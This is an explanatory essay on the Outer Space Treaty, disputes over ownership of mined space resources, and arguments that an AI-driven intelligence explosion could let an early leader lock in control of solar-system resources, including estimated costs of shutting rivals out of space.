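# Space Resource Claims, the Outer Space Treaty and Lock-in After an Intelligence Explosion

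## What does the Outer Space Treaty forbid, and what does it leave open?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the founding agreement of international space law. It allows its 118 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, to explore and use space freely, but forbids "national appropriation", which means taking any part of space as their own. Diplomats finished the text in December 1966, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, and included no rule on who owns material mined in space. The omission did little harm while nobody could mine there. It may matter much more now, because almost all the resources humanity could ever reach lie beyond the Earth. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies rapid AI progress, are among those who worry about an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI that does AI research. A country or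 company that emerged from one far ahead of its rivals might take enormous amounts of resources before anyone else could follow. They fear this could lead to lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power or property, becomes nearly impossible to reverse.

### Why Washington and Moscow agreed

The treaty grew out of arms control. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which includes a short official history, traces the talks to 1957, when the United States proposed international checks on tests of space objects. The Soviet Union, then testing its first intercontinental missile, refused. For some years it would discuss space only as part of general disarmament, and it demanded that the United States close its missile bases abroad. It dropped the demand about the bases after the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the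 atmosphere, in space and under water. Both governments submitted draft treaties on 16 June 1966, and by December they had agreed on a text.

The United States and the Soviet Union were both preparing to land people on the Moon, and neither could be sure of arriving first. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons 1967), a drafting history by two NASA lawyers, reports that the delegates wanted rules in place before any landing. By accepting a ban on claims, each side gave up the chance to claim territory but removed the risk that the other would claim it first. The model was the Antarctic Treaty, and the stated aim, according to the U.S. Department of State, was to prevent "a new form of colonial competition". Banning claims was easier in space than in Antarctica, where seven states already had claims that the Antarctic Treaty did not require them to renounce. No state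 had claimed any part of the Moon, not even the Soviet Union after its probe carrying the Soviet flag struck the surface.

The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty hardly discussed minerals. A United Nations committee had decided in 1959 that large-scale exploitation of celestial bodies was too distant to need priority. Article II, the ban on appropriation that is now central to arguments about space mining, took up only a few minutes of debate in 1966. It was a dispute over tracking stations that nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted an American station to offer the Soviets the same facility, and the United States refused.

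### What the articles require

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty allows every state to explore and use space without discrimination, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Exploration and use must serve "the benefit and … the interests of all countries" and are the "province of all mankind". The binding force of the benefit clause is doubtful. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador who negotiated the treaty, told the Senate that the clause stated general goals. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the United States remained free to decide how to share the benefits of its space activities. Yet Goldberg also told the United Nations, as Dembling and Arons record, that space was open "not just to the big powers or the first arrivals". On the American reading, then, a spacefaring state must leave space open to other states but does not owe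 them a fixed share of the proceeds.

Article II of the treaty forbids states to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body "by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or "by any other means". The treaty does not define appropriation, and two delegates complained at the time that the word was vague. The Soviet delegate had said the ban covered asserting national claims through any human activity. *Meteoroid Stream Formation Due to the Extraction of Space Resources from Asteroids* (2019) identifies a remaining gap, which is that the text does not distinguish between owning a celestial body and earning money from it. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) finds no special guidance in the treaty on interstellar travel, but reads Articles I and II as covering any region of space, including other star systems.

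Article VI makes it hard to argue that a company may appropriate territory in space when a state may not. Some free-market writers have argued this because Article II mentions only national appropriation. But under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including private ones, and must ensure that those activities conform to the treaty. They must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do there. A government that licensed a firm to fence off a crater as private land would have to explain how it was meeting its duty to ensure conformity with the treaty.

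Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over the objects on its registry and over their crews, and landing or building an object on a celestial body does not change who owns it. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A state must consult others before going ahead if it has reason to think its plans would cause potentially harmful interference with their activities, and a state that fears such interference may ask for consultations. The article does not require states to reach agreement, and the treaty sets up no tribunal.

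Article XII opens stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable advance notice. In the negotiations, the Americans first wanted access "at all times", while the Soviets wanted host and visitor to agree on the time of each visit, which the Americans thought would amount to a veto. The final wording provides for notice, consultation and precautions against danger and disruption. The American negotiator, Goldberg, said on the record that the notice requirement gives the host no right to refuse a visit.

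Any party can also withdraw from the treaty under Article XVI, one year after giving written notice. It is less certain that the state would then be free to claim the Moon. The treaty's ban on such claims is almost identical to one in a declaration that the General Assembly adopted unanimously in 1963. Dembling and Arons treat that declaration as evidence of customary international law, which can bind a state independently of any treaty.

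### Who owns what a miner digs up?

The right to mine is less contested than the right to keep what one mines. In 1966 the French delegate took the word "use" in Article I to mean exploitation and gave extracting minerals from the Moon as a future example. Most delegations seem to have agreed with him, and the same view survives in the current United Nations talks. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025), by Freeland and Ahmed, who chair the working group on the subject, lists the freedom of states to conduct such activities among the points on which members broadly agree. Governments disagree about whether a miner who extracts a tonne of ice owns it against everybody else.

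Those who think miners may own what they extract in space usually compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though no state may claim the water. In 1961, before the treaty existed, Adlai Stevenson, then American ambassador to the United Nations, likened the freedom of space to the freedom of the seas, though he did not mention fish. Practice also seems to support ownership. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the rock and soil they brought back from the Moon, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned a few specks of the Soviet material in New York. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), submitted by a group that favours private settlement of space, adds an argument from the later and little-ratified Moon Agreement, which bars ownership of natural resources "in place". It argues that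 a resource is no longer in place once a miner has removed it, so the ban no longer applies.

The opposing case rests on the last words of Article II, which bans national appropriation "by any other means". Ice in a crater is part of the Moon, so on this view anyone who digs it up, keeps it for good and shuts others out has appropriated part of the Moon, whatever the paperwork calls it. The ban would apply to companies too. *Star Wars* (2025), a report from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, argues that private property depends on a state to guarantee it, so a ban on states also binds their citizens. The old legal maxim that nobody can give what they do not have supports the same conclusion. If the United States owns nothing in the crater, an American licence cannot convey ownership of the ice, even under the 2015 statute that recognises such ownership.

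The permissive side has a good reply to this, which is that the state does not transfer ownership. A fishing boat's home country does not own the fish in the ocean either. It only recognises in its courts that the crew own the fish they catch. Besides, a freedom to use lunar water would be odd if nobody could acquire the water, since drinking it or burning it as rocket fuel already deprives everyone else of it.

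The best argument against comparing space mining to fishing on the high seas is that ice differs from fish in ways that matter. Fish breed and move, and a trawler leaves after its catch, whereas an ice deposit stays in place, does not grow back on any timescale relevant to a miner, and needs heavy equipment on the site. Deep seabed minerals are a closer match, and the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention made those the common heritage of mankind instead of leaving them to whoever dug first. The lunar samples are weak evidence that mining is allowed, since removing a few hundred kilograms of rock for laboratories left the Moon as available as before, and Article I protects scientific investigation in its own right. But the seabed example also supports the case for allowing mining, because states needed an express agreement to take seabed minerals out of the general freedom of the seas, and most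 states have never joined such an agreement for space.

The treaty's text and drafting record somewhat favor the permissive reading on extraction itself. Delegates talked about mining the Moon in 1966 and did not object, which is hard to reconcile with Common Wealth's claim that until recently the treaty was understood to prevent every form of appropriation, including of resources. The permissive reading is weaker when deposits are scarce. If one operator can empty the only good site, space is hardly "free for exploration and use by all States" for those who come later. The reading is also harder to apply to small asteroids. *Resource extraction in outer space* discusses a 2023 NASA contract with the company TransAstra for an inflatable bag that could envelop an object in space, and compares the idea to the right of capture in mining law on Earth. If a company bags a whole asteroid, it is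 hard to argue that it took only the resource and not the celestial body.

Governments have not settled whether extracting space resources counts as national appropriation. The topic first appeared on the agenda of the United Nations' legal subcommittee on space only in 2017, on a Belgian proposal (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*). The 2025 draft by Freeland and Ahmed puts the sentence that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" in a separate part for proposals without common support. Elsewhere in the draft, a proposed clause in brackets calls space resources "an integral part of outer space", which would presumably bring them under the ban on appropriation. In April 2026, the working group was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations'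 *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

### A crater mined for thirty years

Suppose a company licensed by its government lands in a permanently dark crater near the Moon's south pole. For thirty years it digs out ice, splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and sells them as rocket fuel.

Ownership of the ground is the easiest question to answer. Neither the company nor its government owns any of it, even after thirty years. In many legal systems on Earth, a person who openly occupies land for long enough can become its owner. Article II rules that out in space, where nobody can acquire territory through occupation or use.

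No one owns the ice while it lies in the crater. Once it is in the tank, a court in a country whose law permits such ownership would treat it as the company's property, but a court elsewhere might not. Article VIII secures the company's ownership of the drill and the tank but doesn't clearly apply to the tank's contents. This uncertainty may matter less in practice, because the company can sell to customers whose governments accept its title.

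The treaty helps the company most with practical control of the site. *Return to the Moon* (Nelson and Schuman, January 2026) explains how a formal ban on claims can coexist with lasting occupation. Article VIII leaves a state in control of its hardware and people. Article XII presupposes that states will build stations. Article IX requires others to show due regard and to consult before they do anything likely to interfere. Nelson and Schuman see only one way to reconcile these articles with the ban in Article II, which is to accept that occupying part of the Moon is not in itself appropriation. A rival may still land elsewhere in the crater, ask for consultations and send inspectors, but it has no right to make the company move. If the rival's own digging would disturb the mine, it must consult first.

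Nelson and Schuman read the notice requirement in Article XII as letting the builder of a station control access to it. This favours the occupier more than the text does, since the article obliges the builder to open the station and requires only notice and care from the visitor. Goldberg's statement that notice carries no veto also supports the visitor's right of access. A rival still gains little from this, because a right to inspect a mine does not include a right to any of its ice.

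The company would have an even stronger hold if it also occupied the nearest source of power. In *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) describe ridges near the lunar poles that are in sunlight almost all the time. The ridges cover about one square kilometre in total, and at the south pole the patches that are lit more than 70 per cent of the time cover only a few hundred square metres each. Dark craters with ice may cover thousands of square kilometres, so they consider power scarcer than ice. They imagine a scientific team laying a hundred-metre radio antenna along one of these ridges. Any visitor would spoil the data or knock the wire over, so the duty to avoid interference would in effect close the ridge to everyone else, even though the team had made no claim of sovereignty. A mining company's solar panels are sturdier, which would give it a weaker excuse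 to keep visitors away, but they would still fill the ridge.

Nelson and Schuman call it an open question how long an operator could occupy a site before occupation became appropriation. They find very little precedent beyond the Apollo hardware, which has stood on the Moon for more than fifty years. That hardware is a weak precedent for a working mine because it doesn't keep anyone from a resource they want. Politicians may force the issue before more practice accumulates. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, said of the best part of the Moon, where there is both ice and sunlight, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." He was discussing a plan for a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor by 2030, which could free a base from dependence on the sunlit ridges. NASA's directive on the reactor announced no change in policy on claims. A well-advised operator would avoid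 the word "claim" and continue mining while publishing its plans, admitting inspectors and answering every request for consultation.

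## How did the permissive reading of the treaty gain ground?

Around the time of the first Moon landing, governments began trying to agree on who would own the Moon's resources. Few countries joined the resulting treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979. National legislatures then addressed the question, and the United States and its partners later did so in a non-binding set of principles. Each step gave the next government a precedent for treating extraction as compatible with the ban on national appropriation.

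### The Moon Agreement

Argentina, France and Poland raised the issue of lunar resources in the United Nations' legal subcommittee on space in June 1969. The next year Argentina proposed declaring the Moon the "common heritage of mankind". The Soviet Union circulated its own draft in May 1971, and the United States decided to support it. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, a commentary by two space lawyers, quotes a declassified American memorandum from that September that described the draft as redundant and "proposed largely as a time consumer". The lawyers suspect that both powers wanted to keep the committee too busy to restrict their space programmes. One memorandum is weak evidence about the eight years of talks that followed, but it suggests that Washington did not at first expect the treaty to matter.

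Article 11 of the finished agreement makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. This differs from the freedom of the high seas because, as McGill University explains, anyone who exploits the resources must follow rules set by the international community. The article also bars states, companies and individuals from owning the Moon's surface, its subsurface or its resources "in place". The agreement also covers every other celestial body in the solar system, but nothing beyond it.

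The agreement's parties put off writing the mining rules and promised to set up an international regime once exploitation was "about to become feasible". The regime would have to provide for orderly development, sound management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and equitable sharing of the benefits. Equitable sharing did not mean equal shares, since developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon would receive special consideration.

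The agreement left unclear whether anyone could mine before the regime existed. American negotiators insisted that it imposed no moratorium, but McGill University notes that one can read Article 11 as requiring the regime first. A company considering a lunar mine in 1980 therefore faced either a ban of unknown length or a future authority with unknown powers over its profits.

The L5 Society, an American group that promoted space settlement, campaigned against the agreement on these grounds. At Senate hearings in July 1980, its representative, Leigh Ratiner, argued that the agreement was opposed to free enterprise and private property. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel and the chief American negotiator, defended it by comparing it to mining rights inside the United States, but failed to persuade the senators. Ratiner suggested instead a register of claims that would give a claimant "the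 exclusive right to use" the land without owning it.

The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed the Moon Agreement. Many people blame the common heritage principle for the agreement's poor uptake, according to Azevedo (2024), who attributes much of it to misunderstandings of the principle. American opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because most developing countries also stayed out, although the sharing rule favoured them. No mining was in prospect, so they had little to gain from joining soon.

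The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later, the first state to withdraw from one of the five United Nations space treaties. It gave no reason. It had signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles, less than six months before giving notice. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, found the move unsurprising given that signature and the kingdom's ambitions in space.

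The agreement's failure helped supporters of the permissive reading, who could now argue that governments had considered an international sharing scheme and declined it. But a state does not accept the opposite rule by staying out of a treaty. For almost all states, the legal position remained what it had been under the Outer Space Treaty.

### Congress acts, and others copy

In November 2015 the United States enacted the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which entitles American citizens and firms that recover space resources commercially to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" what they obtain. The right begins only when the company has the material. A firm that spends years mapping an ice deposit gains no right to the deposit under the Act, and cannot use the Act to keep out a competitor who starts digging nearby.

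The Act requires companies to respect the international obligations of the United States. It also states that the country is not, by passing the law, asserting sovereignty, exclusive rights, jurisdiction or ownership over any celestial body. This disclaimer addresses the charge that Congress was claiming territory, but not the objection that taking the ice is itself appropriation.

Several delegations, including Russia's, objected to the Act in the United Nations' legal subcommittee in 2016, arguing that one country should not use domestic law to settle a question that concerned every party to the treaty. The board of the International Institute of Space Law, a professional association of space lawyers, had been less critical. It had already called the Act a possible interpretation of the treaty, because the treaty does not clearly prohibit taking resources. The objectors had no tribunal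 to turn to. They got a discussion item on the subcommittee's agenda in 2017, but the Act stayed in force.

Luxembourg passed a law that same year. Its French text calls space resources "susceptibles d'appropriation" (capable of appropriation), the same word Article II uses for what states may not do. Foreign investors can use the law if they obtain an authorisation and have a company based in Luxembourg. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2019. Japan's 2021 law gives a licensed operator ownership of what it extracts under an approved plan. By then, a government drafting such a law could point to earlier ones that had remained in force despite objections.

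In 2020 NASA tried to create some actual trade by awarding four contracts for small amounts of lunar soil. They were worth about $25,000 in total, and one company charged only a dollar. NASA's head, Jim Bridenstine, presented the purchases as a way to establish that companies may own and sell what they collect. The Japanese company ispace, which won one of the contracts, received the first licence under Japan's law, but its landers crashed in 2023 and 2025.

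Lawyers disagree about how strongly these laws support the permissive reading. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says they appear inconsistent with the Outer Space Treaty. Su, a legal scholar at Wuhan University, argues that the ban on appropriation does not cover non-living resources, and sees a clear trend among states towards treating the exploitation of these resources as a freedom. The trend is narrow, since only four of the treaty's 118 parties have special laws, and the practice so far consists mostly of legislation because the companies have had almost nothing to sell.

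### The Artemis Accords

In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order stating that the United States does not view space as a global commons. The order rejected the Moon Agreement and directed American diplomats to object if anyone treated that agreement as customary international law. Six months later the United States and seven partners, including Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon, Mars and other celestial bodies.

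The signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves room to argue that some extraction would break the treaty. The signatories also promise to tell the United Nations and the public about their extraction, and to use their experience to help develop international rules. McGill University points out that this assumes they will start extracting before such rules exist. The Moon Agreement can be read as requiring the rules to come first.

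The Accords also introduce safety zones, which are areas around an operation where others should coordinate with the operator to avoid harmful interference. Suppose the ice mine in the polar crater throws up dust that could damage machinery two kilometres away. The government responsible for the mine would announce a zone reaching about that far, notify the United Nations and explain the boundary if asked. It should base the size on accepted science and engineering, adjust the zone as the work changes, and end it when the work stops. The signatories also commit to respecting free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

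Formally, a safety zone is a way of carrying out the treaty's existing duty to consult and gives nobody title to the ground, but in practice it could still favour whoever arrives first. The operator's own government draws the boundary, no outside body has to approve it, and a "temporary" zone lasts as long as the operation does, which for the mine would be thirty years. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, trace the advantage of arriving first to the treaty itself. The Accords give governments an agreed procedure for using that advantage.

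The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty, so ignoring them would not in itself break international law. They apply directly to the work of civil space agencies. Governments have found them easy to sign. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026), and Vietnam became the 78th later that month.

That number could eventually affect the law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. McGill University raises the possibility that the Accords will come to qualify, but takes no position. They do not seem to qualify yet, because at least forty parties to the Outer Space Treaty have not signed them, including two of the three states that have sent people into orbit on their own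 rockets.

### Those two states, and the ones in both camps

China and Russia have declined to join the Accords. Including China would have been hard anyway, because a US law, the Wolf Amendment of 2011, bars NASA from most cooperation with Chinese government bodies. Russia's space agency called the 2020 executive order an attempt to expropriate outer space, and Russia has since joined China in planning a separate Moon base. Both countries object at least partly because the United States is writing the rules outside the United Nations, so their refusal does not mean that either wants to keep the Moon free of mining. Su's work shows that a Chinese jurist can defend extraction under the same treaty.

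At least nine of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed the Accords: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Peru and Uruguay. Australia told the United Nations space committee that it considers the two compatible, and Mexico seems to agree. Their position is reasonable, since the Moon Agreement bans ownership of resources in place and the Accords claim no such ownership. A party could support extraction in principle but wait for the international regime before extracting anything itself. That would become difficult if one of its own companies wanted to start mining without the regime.

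A 2023 McGill University commentary predicted that the choices of Australia, Mexico, France and India would decide the Moon Agreement's fate within a year, and that a withdrawal by either of the first two would be fatal. Neither had withdrawn by June 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* listed only Saudi Arabia's withdrawal. But India, which had signed the Moon Agreement in 1982 without ratifying it, joined the Accords in 2023, as did the Netherlands. So far, governments have been able to accept the Accords without abandoning the Moon Agreement.

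### Washington since August 2025

Sean Duffy's August 2025 remark about claiming the best part of the Moon for America went well beyond the Accords. Nelson and Schuman could not tell whether he had overlooked the treaty or was signalling a change of policy. Either way, they worry that if senior officials in a leading space power talk openly of claiming lunar territory, other governments may begin to plan for a contest over it.

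Formal policy did not follow him at first. An executive order on commercial space that same month acknowledged the Outer Space Treaty and did not mention lunar claims. In December Jared Isaacman replaced Duffy at NASA. Another order that month called for a landing by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030, but it did not claim territory either.

Some American strategists want to go further. In May 2026 the Mitchell Institute, an air and space power think tank, called for a US military presence on the Moon to deter a Chinese land-grab. Breaking Defense's *Boots on the moon needed to beat 'belligerent' China* describes the proposal as a break with almost sixty years of American support for the treaty, which also forbids military bases on celestial bodies. The institute's experts dismissed new diplomatic norms, saying China would probably ignore them. Beijing describes its lunar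 programme as peaceful and has invited other countries to take part. The proposal is not government policy, and its author, Kyle Puma, conceded that the Space Force's main concern was finding money and people for its work nearer the Earth.

### The attempt to bring the question back to the United Nations

A group of states proposed a United Nations working group on space resources in 2021, and the working group now has a five-year plan to produce recommended principles. Permissive states and Moon Agreement parties are less sharply divided there than one might expect. Luxembourg and the Netherlands (2024) jointly submitted a set of "building blocks" for an international framework, although Luxembourg has a national mining law and the Netherlands belongs to the Moon Agreement.

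The Accords have also shaped the working group's draft, whose disputed sentence on extraction repeats their formula. In the October 2025 version, as quoted by Space Renaissance International, one bracketed addition would limit the sentence by making it subject to other principles in the draft, while another would widen it to cover the use of resources as well as their extraction. Governments that have not accepted the formula are thus trying to amend wording that eight governments adopted in 2020.

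In April 2026 the working group agreed to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and to hold up to six more meetings before the legal subcommittee's next session. According to the United Nations transcript, the first meeting was due on 24 September. In June the working group's parent body, the full space committee, failed to adopt its own report. This left the committee and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda or schedule for 2027, the year the working group is supposed to reach consensus. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez 2026) reports that Italy, as chair, was to seek agreement on a programme by October.

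Martinez blames tension between the major powers, a shortage of United Nations funds and the committee's growth to 110 members, all of whom must agree to any decision. In February the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and China and others resisted. The dispute bears directly on space resources, because a committee that cannot agree on what to call poorer countries will struggle to agree on their share of lunar wealth.

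Under the consensus rule, China or Russia can keep the permissive formula out of an agreed United Nations text, and the United States can block a sharing scheme. But deadlock favors the states that already have mining laws, because their companies can go ahead without an agreement.

### Has anyone broken Article II?

The ban on claiming celestial bodies has held so far. No government has formally claimed any part of the Moon, an asteroid or a planet. That includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which dominated the first decades of spaceflight.

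The record is more mixed for space as a whole. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, where a satellite stays over the same spot on Earth. In a declaration dated March 2024, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, Colombia reaffirmed that its segment of the orbit "is part of Colombia". Other countries' satellites use the orbit anyway. This is mildly encouraging, because a claim that most states reject has given Colombia no control over the orbit. But Colombia also has no means of removing a satellite, and a claim by a country with a working base would be harder to ignore.

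The permissive laws do not repudiate Article II. Congress disclaimed sovereignty, Luxembourg and Japan tied their licences to international obligations, and the Accords require resource contracts to comply with the treaty. These commitments may be legal cover, but other governments can still hold the United States to them, and an official who wanted to annex a crater would have to contradict his own country's statute.

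Large-scale commercial extraction has not begun. Planetary Resources, an American company that had hoped to mine asteroids under the 2015 Act, ran short of money and was bought by a blockchain firm in 2018. Governments have therefore kept their promise not to take territory at a time when holding it would have cost a great deal and earned them almost nothing. No operator has yet used a safety zone to keep a rival from ice they both wanted.

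## Why might an early lead in space become permanent?

Governments have had little reason to grab resources in space while all the equipment for using them must come from Earth. Advanced AI could change this, since robots that mined asteroids and built more robots would need few supplies from Earth and no crew. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a brief technological lead could then become permanent. First, the leading country or company would take so many of the solar system's resources that it outgrew everyone else without fighting them. Then it would send self-replicating probes to other stars. They think star systems are probably defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than seizing it, so whoever arrived first could stay indefinitely. The paper covers this argument in only a few paragraphs, but Moorhouse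 and others at Forethought have since examined parts of it more closely.

### Outgrowing everyone without a fight

The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. (MacAskill and Moorhouse write "two-billionths", which is about four times too high and understates their case.) Humanity uses only about a ten-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar farms in space could multiply the energy supply more than a billion times by capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of it into useful work. A company that built a small fraction of this could dwarf every economy on Earth without taking anything anyone now uses.

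The value of a head start depends on how fast the industry doubles. If the leader starts a time L before the follower and both double in size every T, the leader stays 2^(L/T) times as large. A one-year lead therefore makes the leader 4,096 times as large if they double monthly, but only twice as large if they double yearly. Steady growth keeps this ratio constant, and the lead becomes permanent when the raw material runs out. If both sides doubled monthly until they had used up the asteroids, the one that started a year earlier would own all but about one part in 4,000 of them. With yearly doubling, it would own two-thirds.

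MacAskill and Moorhouse think that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. They imagine a $100,000 humanoid robot that earns its owner $250,000 a year and so pays for itself within six months. They also point out that fruit flies, which are complicated machines, can double their mass in under a week. But a fly feeds on compounds that other organisms have already made, and the robot works in an economy that already has mines, power stations and chip factories. The first industry in space would have to build or import all of these, so its early doublings would probably be much slower than its later ones.

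Growth might also speed up, because a larger economy can run more AI research. In that case, the ratio of the leader's size to its rival's would grow over time. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example of accelerating growth, a leader that starts one unit of time ahead is 20 times as large as its rival at one point and about 150 times as large one unit later.

Their historical comparison is with Russia, which they say expanded fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of the land it inherited. The figure is too high for those dates. Moscow already ruled about 2.5 million square kilometres in 1505, and the Russian Empire covered 22.8 million in 1895, about nine times as much. The increase is fifty-fold only if measured from around 1425.

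Even with the smaller number, Russia is a fair example of a country keeping land after losing the advantage that won it, since Moscow kept Siberia through the fall of both the tsars and the Soviet Union. But Siberia did not make Russia the richest country in Europe or allow it to dominate the others, so it is a poor example of a country outgrowing its rivals. Russia also had to fight many of the people who lived there. The rulers who took Siberia did not lock in their values either, because later governments used the territory for very different ends.

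Gravity may also favour the leader, though better technology could make this advantage small. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, about 22 times as much as lifting it off the Moon. An industry that builds from lunar or asteroid material doesn't have to lift that material from Earth, whereas a latecomer does. But 63 megajoules is only about 17 kilowatt-hours, a few dollars' worth of electricity. Most of the cost of reaching space comes from the rockets, which better technology would make cheaper. A latecomer with self-replicating machines would need to launch only the first few.

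In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone tries to estimate the cost of catching up with the first builder of a Dyson swarm, an enormous number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The swarm's power would be used to mine asteroids for more panels, so its area would grow to about 80 times what the builder launched after four years, and about 150 times after five. If the builder had spent $500 million, a rival who noticed only after four years would have to spend $40 billion to match the swarm. Several governments and technology companies could raise that much, so a rival could still close such a lead for some years, provided that it notices the lead and can manufacture and launch enough panels.

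Stone suggests that a builder might pass the project off as ordinary asteroid mining, but thinks this has only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and wouldn't work for long. One commenter thought even that estimate was too high. Most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

### Would growth on Earth settle the contest first?

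Tom Davidson, a senior researcher at Forethought, replied to Stone by questioning whether space adds much to the danger. He guessed that the Earth has room for so much more growth that, before anyone left the planet, one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else without effective opposition. He acknowledged that this might be wrong.

Simple arithmetic supports him if growth is very fast. Humanity could multiply its energy use about 10,000 times before it matched all the sunlight reaching the Earth. That takes 13 doublings, or little more than a year at one doubling a month. A rival a year behind would be thousands of times smaller, and the leader would hardly need asteroids to dominate it. If energy use doubled yearly instead, a rival a year behind would be half the leader's size and have 13 years to respond. Space therefore matters most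 if leads on Earth are too small to settle the contest there. But more room doesn't by itself widen a lead. For that, the leader must either grow faster in space than its rivals grow on Earth, or stop them from following.

Another commenter accepted that a one-year gap would be decisive, and concluded that no capable rival would allow one. Waiting a year while a competitor doubled every month would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replied that a gap could arise if the rivals were putting everything into growth on Earth, or fighting for survival, while a weaker country made an enormous bet on space. This is plausible for the first few doublings, when the bet would look foolish. Once it was visibly succeeding, any rival with the same technology would have strong reason to copy it.

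Stone guesses that the contest on Earth has about a 70 per cent share in determining the long-term future and the contest for the Sun's energy about 30 per cent. Stone calls the share from settling other stars a rounding error.

### The price of shutting rivals out

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) argue in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* that industry in space should eventually outgrow industry on Earth. In some orbits a solar panel receives five to seven times as much usable energy per square metre as on the ground, and waste heat will limit growth on Earth. But a rival that could also reach space would have the same advantages. Stone and colleagues therefore estimate what lock-out, their term for denying rivals access to space, would cost a first mover.

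Soft lock-out involves no force. The first mover takes the scarcest assets, such as useful orbits, radio spectrum and the best sites on the Moon, and rivals have to make do with worse ones. A company might do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* finds that data centres in orbit could compete with those on Earth once launch costs fall to around $100 per kilogram, and a large enough fleet could fill an orbital band. Stone and colleagues estimate that soft lock-out would add $49–73 billion, or about 5–7 per cent, to the cost of a presence in space worth roughly $1 trillion, an increase that a serious rival would pay.

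A single actor may not be able to take all the best lunar sites. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists Chinese, Indo-Japanese, European and American missions bound for the area around the south pole, several of them aiming for within a degree or so of the pole itself. If these missions lead to lasting bases, several countries will already be there when AI makes large-scale industry possible.

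Hard lock-out means using force. Stone and colleagues focus on satellites carrying interceptors that would destroy rockets as they climb from Earth. They estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford this, and is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence, Golden Dome, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over the same period.

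The hard lock-out figures assume existing prices for launch and hardware, and rivals who keep using today's fixed launch sites. The second assumption matters a great deal because, at any moment, most interceptors in low orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) treats the "absentee ratio", the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of a target, as the central quantity in sizing such a system. Suppose that one interceptor in 300 is within reach of a given launch pad, and that each shot succeeds. Stopping one rocket then takes 300 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten rockets launched together takes 3,000. A rival with cheap rockets could make the leader buy hundreds of interceptors for each rocket it added to a simultaneous launch. It could also launch from ships, or from places the designers had not planned for.

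Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the use of such a system for missile defence altogether. Stopping a rival's launches to orbit would be easier in one respect, because a rocket going to orbit burns its engines for eight or nine minutes, much longer than a ballistic missile does. The leader might also face few rockets at first. A November 2026 Forethought podcast with Parrack and Davidson, *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. But a single rocket that got through might carry the first machines of a self-replicating industry, so an imperfect blockade would not keep a capable rival out for long.

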